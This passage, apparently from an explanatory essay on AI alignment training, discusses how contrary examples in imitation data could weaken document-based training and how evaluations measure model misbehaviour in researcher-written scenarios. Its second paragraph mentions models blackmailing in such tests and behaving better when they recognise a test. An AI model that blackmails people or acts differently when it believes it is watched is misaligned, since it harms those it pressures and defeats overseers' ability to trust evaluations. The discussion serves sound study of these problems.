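In Baines and colleagues' tests, contrary examples weakened the effect of documents when they made up only 2% of the data. Records of human conduct would contain far more of them. In the invented bus log, for example, 70% of passengers stay seated. A model fine-tuned to imitate that log could well learn to stay seated, even if it was also trained on documents about giving up seats to pregnant women. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments used records of human behaviour. A developer could also label the contrary cases as violations instead of training the model to copy them.

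The tests measure how often a model misbehaves in scenarios that researchers wrote, and a model may behave better partly because it recognises a test, as OpenAI notes. Almost everybody would condemn blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate is an improvement by nearly any standard, but it does not show how a model handles questions on which people disagree, such as how bluntly an assistant should criticise a conspiracy theory. OpenAI examined questions of that kind separately, by comparing its Model Spec with the public's rankings. The training experiments did not measure whether the public agreed with the specification or with what the trained models did.
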